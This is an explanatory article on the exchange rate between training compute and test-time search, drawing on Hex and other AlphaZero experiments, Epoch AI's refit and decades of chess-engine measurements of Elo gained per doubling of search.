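# Do the exchange rates between training and search measured in board games hold for language model reasoning?

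## What does it mean to trade training compute for thinking time?

A program built on a neural network uses computation at two stages. Its developers first train the network once, adjusting its numerical parameters using large amounts of data or practice. The finished network then does more computation for every chess move or answer. Researchers call the arithmetic operations of the first stage training compute and those of the second test-time compute, or inference compute. Adding to either usually makes the program better. How far can one replace the other? For example, if a company trains a model with a tenth of the compute, how much more must the model compute per answer to perform equally well?

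If test-time compute can substitute for training, a new capability can appear at a high price per use before anyone trains a model that provides it cheaply. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of one puzzle set at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle with 172 times the compute. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5.

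In a more recent case from mathematics, an internal OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes this as a question open for roughly 90 years. The proof took a swarm of 10,000 agents. OpenAI's next batch of results, in October, appears to have come from the same model and needed far less thinking. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also from OpenAI, reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. These figures don't give an exchange rate between training and thinking, because each case involves a single model. Calculating a rate requires at least two models trained with different amounts of compute and brought to the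 same performance.

In a 2023 report on this tradeoff, the research group Epoch AI described some policy implications. Safety evaluators could use large amounts of computation at test time to preview capabilities that ordinary users will have later. AI companies could run models with extra computation per answer on their own research while selling cheaper versions to the public. A rule that licenses or forbids training runs above a certain size would not, by itself, limit what a smaller model can do with enough computation per answer.

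### Counting the operations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the usual estimate of compute per token. Each of the model's N parameters is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model, called a forward pass, takes about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

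Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, uses 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations to generate each token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a reference budget. A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. Training then takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training such a model takes as much compute as generating about 4.2 billion answers of that length.

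The 2N figure is too low for very long answers. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula adds a second term for attention to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. In a network of standard proportions, the second term equals 2N when the text's length in tokens is 12 times the network's width. For a network 8,192 numbers wide, that happens at about 98,000 tokens, a length that some reasoning models now reach.

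### How a game program thinks

The measurements in games come from programs like AlphaZero. DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number that estimates the final result. The program could play the most probable move immediately, but instead it looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position.

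The search consists of many short simulations, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) divides each of them into three phases. In selection, the program walks down the tree, preferring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far and that it has seldom tried. In expansion, it adds the legal moves from the position it has reached at the edge of the tree and has the network evaluate that position. In backpropagation, it uses the new value to update the averages along the path back up the tree. When the budget of simulations runs out, the program plays the move it visited most often. This can be a move that looked poor at first, if the positions after it keep getting good values.

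All of this depends on exact rules. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of them, and used them to work out the position after each move, recognise when a game had ended and score it.

Each simulation runs the network about once, so test-time compute is roughly the number of positions examined (the nodes of the tree) times the compute needed for one run. The operator can change the number of positions freely after training. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move during training. In its match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, it examined about 80,000 positions a second for up to a minute per move. That is up to about 4.8 million positions per move, or 6,000 times as many as in training.

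AlphaZero also used search during training. Its network learned to predict the results of its practice games and to imitate the move probabilities that search produced. Over time, the network could immediately suggest moves that had previously required a search, which is the basic reason training and search can replace each other. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish gives a rough idea of how much search can be replaced by training. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero, and won none of the 100 games. But AlphaZero's network needs far more computation per position than Stockfish's hand-built evaluation, and the two ran on different hardware, so the factor of 900 can't be used as an exchange rate between training and search.

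### How a language model spends more on an answer

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sorts test-time methods for language models into parallel sampling, tree search, multi-turn correction and long chains of thought. The last two both extend a single line of reasoning, which leaves three basic ways to use more compute at test time.

The simplest method is to sample many answers to the same question and choose among them, which takes compute in proportion to the number of answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A hundred attempts will include a correct answer 63% of the time if p is 1%, but only 1% of the time if p is 0.01%. This is why, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, each further problem often takes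 exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. When a verifier (anything that judges candidate answers) or a reward model (a trained network that scores them, and can be wrong) chooses the answer, the method is called best-of-n.

Guided search is closer to what AlphaZero does. The model works in steps, and the system scores each partial attempt and spends its remaining compute on those that look promising. In a related method, the system proposes a solution, tests it and revises it in a loop. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified one such loop, which the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It raised accuracy on a harder set of puzzles from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

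The remaining option is longer reasoning. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes text made up of thinking tokens, each of which takes the usual 2N operations or more. The number of tokens varies enormously. On one puzzle that Chollet and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 thinking tokens and the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Both solved it, so the extra tokens didn't improve the result on that puzzle.

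Systems often combine these methods. The o3 preview drew 6 samples per puzzle in its cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one, and ARC Prize's token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per sample in both. The increase in its score from 75.7% to 87.5% therefore came from drawing more samples of about the same length.

### Reading an exchange rate

Holding performance constant requires a scale for measuring it. Games have Elo, a rating system in which only the differences between ratings matter. A lead of d points means expected odds of 10^(d/400) to one, so a lead of 120 points means about two to one, 200 points about three to one, and 400 points ten to one. Jones (2021) warns in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Tests of language models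 mostly report the share of questions answered correctly.

Compute varies over so many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that researchers plot it on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On a graph with training compute on one such axis and test-time compute on the other, an equal-performance curve connects all versions of a program that reach the same rating, such as 2,000 Elo. The table gives four points on an invented curve, with arbitrary units in each column.

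| Version | Training compute | Test-time compute per move | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | |
| B | 100 | 5 | 5 times |
| C | 10 | 50 | 10 times |
| D | 1 | 5,000 | 100 times |

The exchange rate is the factor by which test-time compute must rise to keep performance equal when training compute falls tenfold. It is 5 between A and B, and 100 between C and D. From A to D, training compute falls tenfold three times while test-time compute rises 5,000 times, so the average rate is the cube root of 5,000, about 17. A developer who relied on this average would greatly overestimate the test-time compute needed to move from A to B and greatly underestimate the amount needed to move from C to D.

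The exchange rate at each point on the plot is ten raised to the power of the curve's steepness there, so a straight line means a constant rate. In Hex, a game in which players try to connect two sides of a board, Jones found roughly straight lines, with ten times the training compute replacing about 15 times the test-time compute.

A curve also has a span, the range over which the exchange works. At one end, the program is using the least search it can, a single node or a single sample. At the other, more search no longer makes up for less training. The exact position of that second end is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counted only the region where the marginal rate, measured in orders of magnitude, was better than 6 to 1.

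Those units need converting before anyone compares results. In Epoch AI's example for AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs, cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, an exchange rate of 10^1.5, or about 32. Whether a rate is favorable also depends on the direction of the trade. Epoch AI also considers overtraining, in which developers train a small model on more data than would minimize loss (prediction error) for the training budget, so that each use takes less compute. In its example, a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten. Reversed, a hundredfold cut in training requires ten times more inference, a rate of only about 3. That low rate suits developers who are short of training compute, but those who want to reduce the compute per answer must increase training by a larger factor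 than they save on inference.

### One answer or all of them

A developer trains a model once but spends thinking compute on every answer, so which model uses less compute in total depends on the number of answers as well as the exchange rate. Suppose a large model takes 10²⁴ operations to train and 10¹⁴ per answer. A small model takes 10²³ to train and, at an exchange rate of 15, needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations to match each answer. The small model saves 9 × 10²³ operations in training, but its extra 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer use up that saving after about 640 million answers. To minimize total compute, a developer should therefore train the small model for a million answers and the large one for a trillion.

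Popular services pass that point quickly. Epoch AI imagined 300 million users, each asking one question a day, a pace that produces 640 million answers in a little over two days. At 1,000 tokens per question, it estimated that a year of use would take about ten times as much compute as training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By contrast, a famous open problem needs solving only once, so even a huge amount of compute spent on it can be tiny compared with what training a better model would take. Anyone who already has the trained model can leave its training compute out of the calculation.

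The number of answers a model will have to give affects which model to train. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that training a smaller model for longer is the better choice if it will handle enough requests. Roberts and colleagues extended the argument to repeated sampling. They fixed one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for inference, 2Nk per token, and looked for the best combination of model size (N), training data (D) and number of samples (k). Small, heavily overtrained models did much better than models that followed the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters on fairly simple tasks, so the forecasts for large models are extrapolations. The result of Snell and colleagues' 2024 comparison of a small language model with one 14 times larger also depended partly on how many answers the models would have to give.

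### What board games supply and most language tasks lack

The rules of the game give AlphaZero an exact simulator, a program that returns the true result of any action, so its search can go twenty moves deep and still track the position exactly. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods outside games, notes that AlphaZero needs a model of its environment to search at all. A language model planning a negotiation or a laboratory experiment has to predict the result of each step, and its errors can build up as it looks further ahead.

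Games also end in a clear outcome. AlphaZero scored every finished game as −1, 0 or +1. An essay or a diagnosis often has no such score, so another model has to evaluate it. ARC Prize believed that o3 reasons by searching through chains of thought, and saw its reliance on an evaluator model as a weakness, because a model that can't check its judgments against real results can make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

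Finally, board games have a small, fixed set of moves. Silver and colleagues' program chose among 362 possible moves in Go and 4,672 encoded moves in chess, most of them illegal in any given position. Kaplan and colleagues' models chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Very few of those strings make sense, and a good model gives the rest almost no probability, but the search still has no short list of alternatives to work through.

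Some language tasks are close to games. In a formal proof language such as Lean, the computer computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step and checks whether the proof is complete. This provides a simulator and a clear outcome, as in a game, but the next step can be almost any expression. Programming with automatic tests is partly similar, as long as the tests cover what the user wants.

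## What exchange rate did the Hex experiments find?

Hex players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and one of them always eventually connects their two sides, so there are no draws. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. He saved about 2,800 snapshots of the models during training, covering a wide range of training compute.

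On boards this small, the Hex program MoHex can play perfectly. Jones anchored his ratings to it, so a rating of 0 means perfect play and every weaker program has a negative rating. A program rated −400 would win about one game in eleven against a perfect opponent. Most games have no such absolute reference point, so their ratings only compare a program with other imperfect players.

All the models searched 64 nodes per move during training. To study the tradeoff, Jones then varied the 9×9 models' search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, later fitted a curve to the results for one of these networks and put its compute at about 4.1 million operations per node, so each move took between about 4.1 million and 2.1 billion operations. Since search during training stayed the same, any difference in strength along the curve comes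 from search at test time.

### Fifteen times the search for a tenth of the training

For each tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 and keep the same rating. This trade is no longer possible once the search is down to one node. More training can still make the program stronger, but it can't reduce the compute per move unless the network gets smaller.

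At a constant exchange rate, each tenfold cut in training multiplies the search needed by 15. Suppose a network plays at some rating with one node per move, or 4.1 million operations. A network of the same size with a tenth of the training would need 15 nodes, or about 62 million operations, to play equally well. With a hundredth of the training, it would need 225 nodes, or about 930 million operations. With a thousandth, it would need 3,375 nodes. The largest search that Jones tried was 512 nodes, which at this rate makes up for a cut in training of about 200 times, so the measurements can't show whether the rate holds for much larger cuts.

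Jones counted operations, and the number of nodes can change by a different factor. A program with less training compute often has a smaller network too, which needs fewer operations per node. If it needs a third as many, 15 times the compute is enough to search 45 times as many nodes. Someone who reads the rate of 15 as a number of nodes would give the smaller program too little search.

### What a tenfold increase in training adds

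Jones also measured the effect of training compute alone. Among the best models at each level of training compute, a tenfold increase added about 500 Elo until the models approached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones compared this with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the player with the highest number wins.

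In this model, if one player draws *a* numbers and the other draws *b*, each of the *a* + *b* numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two-thirds when *a* is twice *b*.

In the toy model, a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo. The Hex slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute gives 500 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 150 Elo per doubling, or a win rate of about 70%. With ten times the compute, the toy model gives a lead of 400 Elo, or ten wins for each loss, while the Hex slope gives 500 Elo, or about 18 wins for each loss. The toy model therefore describes a single doubling fairly well, but it understates how quickly Hex programs improve with training.

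Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, express the same difference as an exponent. They give each player a strength γ, such that the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. If the rating rises by *c* Elo for each tenfold increase in compute *C*, then

γ ∝ C^α, where α = c/400.

The toy model has an exponent of exactly 1. Neumann and Gros estimate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data, or 520 Elo per tenfold increase.

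The toy model also includes only one kind of compute, so it can't explain why ten times the training should replace fifteen times the search.

### Why search can replace training

Jones attributes the exchange rate to search solving a much narrower problem than training. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's judgment across all the positions it might meet. A 9×9 board has 81 cells, each empty or occupied by one of two players, which allows up to 3⁸¹ arrangements, or about 4 × 10³⁸, although many of them can't occur in a real game. Most of what a network learns is irrelevant to any particular move, so a small amount of computation aimed at that move can replace a much larger amount of training.

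*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) supports part of this account. It examined Jones's strongest agent at 21 points in its training. It looked for Hex concepts in the network's internal activity and tested whether the agent used them on specially designed boards. With search, the agent could use concepts in play before its network had learned to represent them. This is what one would expect if search temporarily supplies what more training would later build into the network.

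This argument explains why a little search can replace a lot of training, but not why the rate is 15 rather than 5 or 50, or why it should stay the same as programs get stronger.

### A refit with curves

A constant rate can't hold all the way to perfect play, because no amount of compute can raise a program's rating any further. Epoch AI repeated and extended Jones's measurements, and found that strength followed an S-curve in both training and search. It improved slowly at first, then steadily, then slowly again. Epoch AI fitted the ratings with the formula

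Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes searched per move, and E is a constant. The functions σ₁ and σ₂ are S-curves, each with its own parameters. Their shape comes from the broken power laws of Caballero and colleagues, and apart from constants that set the height and scale, each curve has the form

d₀ log(1 + e^((x − x₀)/d₀)) − d₁ log(1 + e^((x − x₁)/d₁))

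where x is the logarithm of C or M. When x is well below x₀, both terms are close to zero and the curve is flat. Between x₀ and x₁ the first term grows in a nearly straight line. Above x₁ the second term grows equally fast and cancels any further increase, so the curve is flat again. The values of d₀ and d₁ determine how gradual the two bends are.

Because the formula adds the two curves, the exchange rate depends only on their slopes. Suppose that at some point a tenfold increase in training adds s₁ Elo and a tenfold increase in nodes adds s₂ Elo. A program with a tenth of the training then needs 10^(s₁/s₂) times as many nodes to keep its rating. If s₁ is 240 and s₂ is 200, for example, the factor is 10^1.2, or about 16. The factor is constant when both curves are in their straight middle sections, as Jones found. If the training curve flattens first, s₁ falls toward zero and the factor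 falls toward 1, so a program with somewhat less training needs almost no extra search. If the search curve flattens first, the factor grows without limit, and no realistic amount of search can make up for less training.

Epoch AI reported that at low playing strength, a tenfold cut in training compute could be offset by slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute, or about 40 times as much. Closer to perfect play, a cut of 1.6 orders of magnitude in training compute could be offset by only 1.1 orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute. That works out to about 5 times as much test-time compute for each tenfold cut in training.

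| Fit and strength | Cut in training compute | Rise in test-time compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, 9×9 board | 10 times | 15 times | 15 |
| S-curves, low strength | 10 times | 40 times | 40 |
| S-curves, near perfect play | 40 times | 13 times | 5 |
| S-curves, at perfect play | none possible | none possible | no exchange |

The rate of 15 falls between 40 and 5, close to their geometric mean of 14. A single line drawn through results at many levels of strength could easily hide a change of this size. The figures also measure slightly different things. Epoch AI averaged over the whole span of each curve, up to its cutoff at a trade of 6 orders of magnitude for 1. Its averages therefore include stretches near the ends of the curves where the exchange rate is worse, and the rate in the middle of the low-strength curve is probably better than 40.

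The difference still matters to developers. If they assumed a rate of 15 when cutting a weak program's training tenfold, they would provide less than half the test-time compute needed according to the refit. For a program close to perfect play, they would provide three times as much as needed.

The rate falls near perfect play because training stops helping before search does. In the refit, larger networks with more training can't by themselves get past about −500 Elo, where a program would score about 5% against a perfect opponent, so the rest of the improvement has to come from search. Extra training is then worth little, and a little more search can make up for a large cut in it. At perfect play both S-curves must be at their maximum, which leaves a single combination of training and search that uses the least compute. Epoch AI classes this as a tradeoff whose span shrinks as performance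 approaches its limit.

Hex developers can also overtrain a small network so that each node takes less compute. When Epoch AI combined this choice with a change in the amount of search, the span of the exchange was close to the sum of the two separate spans. In Hex, the span therefore depends on how much the developer can vary both the size of the network and the length of the search.

### Larger boards and other games

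Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search only on the 9×9 board, so the rate could differ on larger boards. He found that the performance available from a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew, but this result concerns how hard the game is to learn, not the exchange rate.

*Hexbot Part 4* (2026), a hobby project, gives some informal evidence from an 11×11 board. It trained an AlphaZero-style network for 24 hours and tested 142 snapshots of it without any search. For each snapshot, it estimated how many rollouts a plain Monte Carlo tree search with no network would need to win half the games. The latest snapshots reached the test's upper limit of 100 million rollouts, so one evaluation of a trained network can replace a very large search by an untrained program. But a rollout and a network evaluation take very different amounts of compute, and the opponent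 was untrained, so the result doesn't give a point on Jones's curves.

Neumann and Gros made the most extensive measurements in other games. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago (in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move) and Oware (in which players capture seeds). In all three games, the best agents' ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as in Hex, but much less steeply.

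| Game or model | Exponent α | Elo per tenfold training compute | Win rate with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 500–520 | 70–71% |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | about 150 | 56% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different. They suggest that the cause could be the type of game or the design of the networks, since Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Their figure for Oware is less certain because the largest agents trained badly.

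A lower return to training should reduce the exchange rate if the return to search stays the same. If Connect Four had the same return to search as Hex, a training slope of 220 Elo instead of 500 would reduce the rate from 15 to about 3. But the return to search might also be lower in Connect Four, in which case the rate would fall by less or even rise.

Neumann and Gros come closest to testing this in an appendix on inference. They gave each trained Connect Four agent the same budget of operations per move, so agents with larger networks could search fewer positions. The larger agents still won more often, up to a size that depended on the budget, even though the smallest agents had up to a hundred times as many search steps as the largest. With a large budget, strength followed a power law in network size for all but the largest agents.

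The two authors suggest that this pattern may be related to the one Jones found. Their experiment shows only how to divide a fixed budget per move between a larger network and a longer search. It doesn't replicate his exchange rate, because they didn't look for combinations of training and search that gave equal strength. All the agents had trained for the same number of steps, long past the most efficient point for their training compute.

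More training compute can even make an agent weaker. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks improved play in Oware and Checkers only up to a certain size, after which agents got worse. In Oware, they ruled out the possibility that the agents had reached perfect play, because agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Both games lead to a comparatively small set of endings, so the same late positions appear often in practice games. The larger networks got better at judging those positions and worse at judging the early ones, which matter more. If a developer spends additional training compute on a network past that size, Jones's rule would predict that the agent needs less search to play equally well, when it actually needs more.

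### Search inside the training run

Most of the training compute in these experiments is search, done before each move of the practice games. Neumann and Gros estimate that their agents ran the network forward about 2,000 times for each backward pass. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess system with a similar imbalance. It ran an estimated 100 billion search simulations in training, while its network was shown a position to learn from 837 million times. The rate of 15 is therefore largely an exchange rate between search done in advance, which the network learns to imitate, and search done during the game.

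The exchange may therefore depend on AlphaZero's way of training. Jones used 64 nodes for every practice move, so his results can't show what happens with more or fewer. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared networks trained with a variant of AlphaZero and networks trained with the paper's own method, KLENT, on 9×9 Go, adding the same search procedure to both at test time. Both kinds became stronger with more simulations, so the benefit of search isn't unique to networks trained the AlphaZero way. The experiment measured win rates at different amounts of search but didn't test how much training compute would match them, so it doesn't show whether the two methods have the same exchange rate.

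Braun's chess results show that the rate can depend heavily on what the additional training consists of. Late in the run, he compared three snapshots of the same network using 64 and 400 searches per move. From the earliest snapshot to the latest, the rating rose by 16 Elo with 64 searches, well within the uncertainty of a 100-game match, and didn't rise with 400. But increasing the search from 64 to 400 raised every snapshot's rating by more than 300 Elo. At that stage, a small cut in training would take almost no extra search to offset, so the exchange rate was close to 1.

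In Epoch AI's refit, a low rate appears as programs approach perfect play, but Braun's network was still far from the strongest engines when further training stopped improving it. He concluded that progress would probably require a change such as a larger network, more search during training or a wider range of practice games. Jones avoided this problem by comparing networks of many sizes, so that extra compute could go into a larger network once a smaller one had stopped improving. An exchange rate measured along a single training run would have been very different from his.

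Braun also trained a smaller network with 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the main one. It needed 100,000 searches per move to reach 2,873 Elo, roughly what the main network achieved with 1,000. Because the network was so much smaller, 100 times as many searches took only about seven times as many network operations. This comparison can't give an exchange rate for chess either, because the small network learned from positions that the full training run had already produced. Counting only the small network's own training would leave out most of the compute behind its strength.

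## How much strength does a chess engine gain from each doubling of search?

Braun's chess network gained more than 300 Elo when its search grew from 64 to 400 positions per move, or over 110 Elo per doubling. Chess programmers have measured this gain since at least 1982, on many engines and over a far wider range of search than Jones used in Hex. The chess results cover the gain from search in detail but contain very little about the gain from training.

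### Why depth is a logarithm

Conventional engines like Stockfish search to a chosen depth rather than using Monte Carlo tree search. They try each move, each reply and so on, score the positions they reach, and assume that each side picks its best move. Depth is measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. An engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and continues until its time runs out.

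If an engine examines *b* moves in every position, a search to depth *d* covers about N = b^d positions. Turning this around gives

d = log N / log b

so depth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. If each extra ply adds the same number of Elo, *a*, then each doubling of search adds a / log₂ b. A constant gain per ply is therefore already a logarithmic return on compute, since every further ply multiplies the work by *b*.

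A chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, so a complete search eight plies deep can reach about 656 billion positions (30⁸). The Stockfish project puts the practical limit of a complete search at 8 to 10 plies. Engines search much deeper by discarding unpromising moves (pruning) and searching doubtful ones less deeply, while extending important lines such as checks. The project's *Useful data* page lists how many positions Stockfish 18, released in 2026, examined in one search from the starting position.

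| Depth in plies | Positions examined | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,835 | |
| 20 | 782,174 | 162 times |
| 30 | 8,033,656 | 10 times |
| 40 | 59,844,966 | 7 times |
| 50 | 494,944,083 | 8 times |

*b* averages about 1.5 over all 50 plies. Beyond depth 20, each ply required searching only about 24% more positions, so doubling the search added about three plies.

An extra ply of depth also takes different amounts of search in different engines. Stockfish 10 needs to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, because the newer version prunes far more of the search tree. Elo per doubling is therefore a safer unit than Elo per ply for comparing engines.

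### Twenty games were too few

Ken Thompson began the measurements in 1982 by having two copies of Belle, then the computer world champion, play each other with one searching a ply deeper. Over depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply gained Belle an average of 246 Elo. Thompson and Joe Condon ran a second experiment in 1983, over depths of 4 to 9 plies, and found an average gain of 217 Elo per ply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews this work and the studies that followed. If each ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, which is plausible for such machines, 246 Elo per ply is about 100 Elo per doubling.

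Belle's strength rose almost in a straight line as it searched deeper, although most people had expected the gains to shrink. Other programs gave similar results up to 9 plies. Hitech gained an average of 195 Elo per ply, Phoenix 228 and The Turk about 200. A 1994 experiment on the parallel program Zugzwang measured doublings of speed directly. The average gain was 109 Elo per doubling over nine successive doublings, with no sign of a decline.

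These matches were too short to reveal one. If a player scores a fraction *w* of the points in *n* games, the standard error of that score is

s = √(w(1 − w)/n)

Thompson's matches had 20 games each. For a score of 75%, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, or from about 40 to 480 Elo. A fall in the gain from 250 Elo to 100 could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 games, the interval would be 167 to 217 Elo. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, but the published matches between neighbouring depths had 16 to 80.

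He then ran an experiment of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time. In 2,500 of the 17,150 games, identical copies played each other to check that the openings were fair. In the other 14,650, one copy searched a ply deeper, and the copies played each opening twice, swapping colours between games.

| Depths in plies | Games | Score of the deeper copy | Draws | Elo gain |
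|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two matches lie entirely above those for the last four, so the decline is real. Its shape is less certain, because Heinz couldn't strictly rule out a constant gain up to 8 plies followed by a smaller constant gain up to 12, which he thought highly unlikely.

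### From plies to doublings

The gain per ply can shrink with depth even if the gain per doubling doesn't, because each extra ply can also require a smaller proportional increase in search. In the Stockfish project's tests, an extra ply gained 191 Elo at depth 8, 162 at depth 10, 89 at depth 12 and 52 at depth 18. Converting these figures to gains per doubling requires knowing how much search each ply takes in actual games. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, found that Stockfish 17.1 played equally well with a fixed depth of 10 and with 8,192 positions per move. At depth 12 it was 34 Elo weaker than with 32,768 positions per move. Each ply in that range was therefore worth a little less than a doubling, and the fall from 162 Elo to 89 can't be due only to deeper plies requiring a smaller increase in search.

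Experimenters can avoid the conversion by giving one copy of an engine twice as much time as another on the same hardware. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reproduces such a test, which Andreas Strangmüller ran in 2016 with Komodo 9.3. He doubled the time eight times and played 3,000 games at each step. Each copy also received extra time per move, equal to 1% of its starting time.

| Starting time per game | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
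|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s v 10 s | 144 | 49% | 7.7 |
| 40 s v 20 s | 133 | 54% | 8.7 |
| 80 s v 40 s | 112 | 58% | 6.8 |
| 160 s v 80 s | 101 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 320 s v 160 s | 93 | 65% | 7.3 |
| 640 s v 320 s | 73 | 70% | 5.8 |
| 1,280 s v 640 s | 59 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 2,560 s v 1,280 s | 51 | 77% | 4.3 |

Stockfish's figures follow the same pattern. In games starting with 60 seconds per player, a copy with eight times the time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo, or 73 for each of the three doublings. In 10-second games, the gain was about 131 Elo per doubling, but that figure comes from adding the results of two matches. Eight processor threads beat one thread by 327 Elo, and one thread with eight times the time beat eight threads by 66.

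The project estimates that making the engine 1% faster gains 2.1 Elo in 10-second games and 1.43 in 60-second games, or about 146 and 100 Elo per doubling. These figures are consistent with the lower values of 131 and 73 because they cover only the start of the curve, before the gains have shrunk.

The results for eight times the thinking time predate Stockfish's use of NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions, according to Uski's *SMP SF Formula*. More recent gains can be calculated from matches in which the Stockfish project gave Stockfish 14 extra time against Stockfish 17. Eight times the time improved Stockfish 14's result by 183 Elo in 10-second games and 118 in 60-second games, or 61 and 39 per doubling. With more evenly balanced openings, the gains were 41 and 21 per doubling.

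The gain also depends on whether the extra compute comes from more processors or more time. In 60-second games, Stockfish gained 179 Elo from running on eight threads instead of one, and 218 Elo from having eight times as long. Parallel search uses the extra operations less efficiently, so a company that adds processors to get answers sooner gains less strength from each extra operation than one that lets the search run longer.

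Leela Chess Zero is the closest chess counterpart to Jones's Hex programs, because it learned by self-play and uses Monte Carlo tree search. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* rated Leela in a set of more than 110,000 games, on a scale tied approximately to human ratings. Leela played at above 2,200 Elo when it examined one position per move and at about 3,000 when it examined 100, a gain of roughly 120 Elo per doubling. Its rating barely rose beyond 10,000 positions, although the tests stopped at 100,000. Leela takes about as long to search 10,000 positions as Stockfish takes to search 10 million.

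### Why the gains shrink

Much of the decline comes from draws. Across Komodo's eight doublings, the copy with less time consistently won 4% to 6% of the games, while the other copy's wins fell from 45% to 19% and draws replaced them. Fritz's results changed in the same way. The Elo formula treats a draw as half a win, so a match with many draws produces a small rating difference. An engine with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws leads by only about 60 Elo, although it won more than nine games for every loss.

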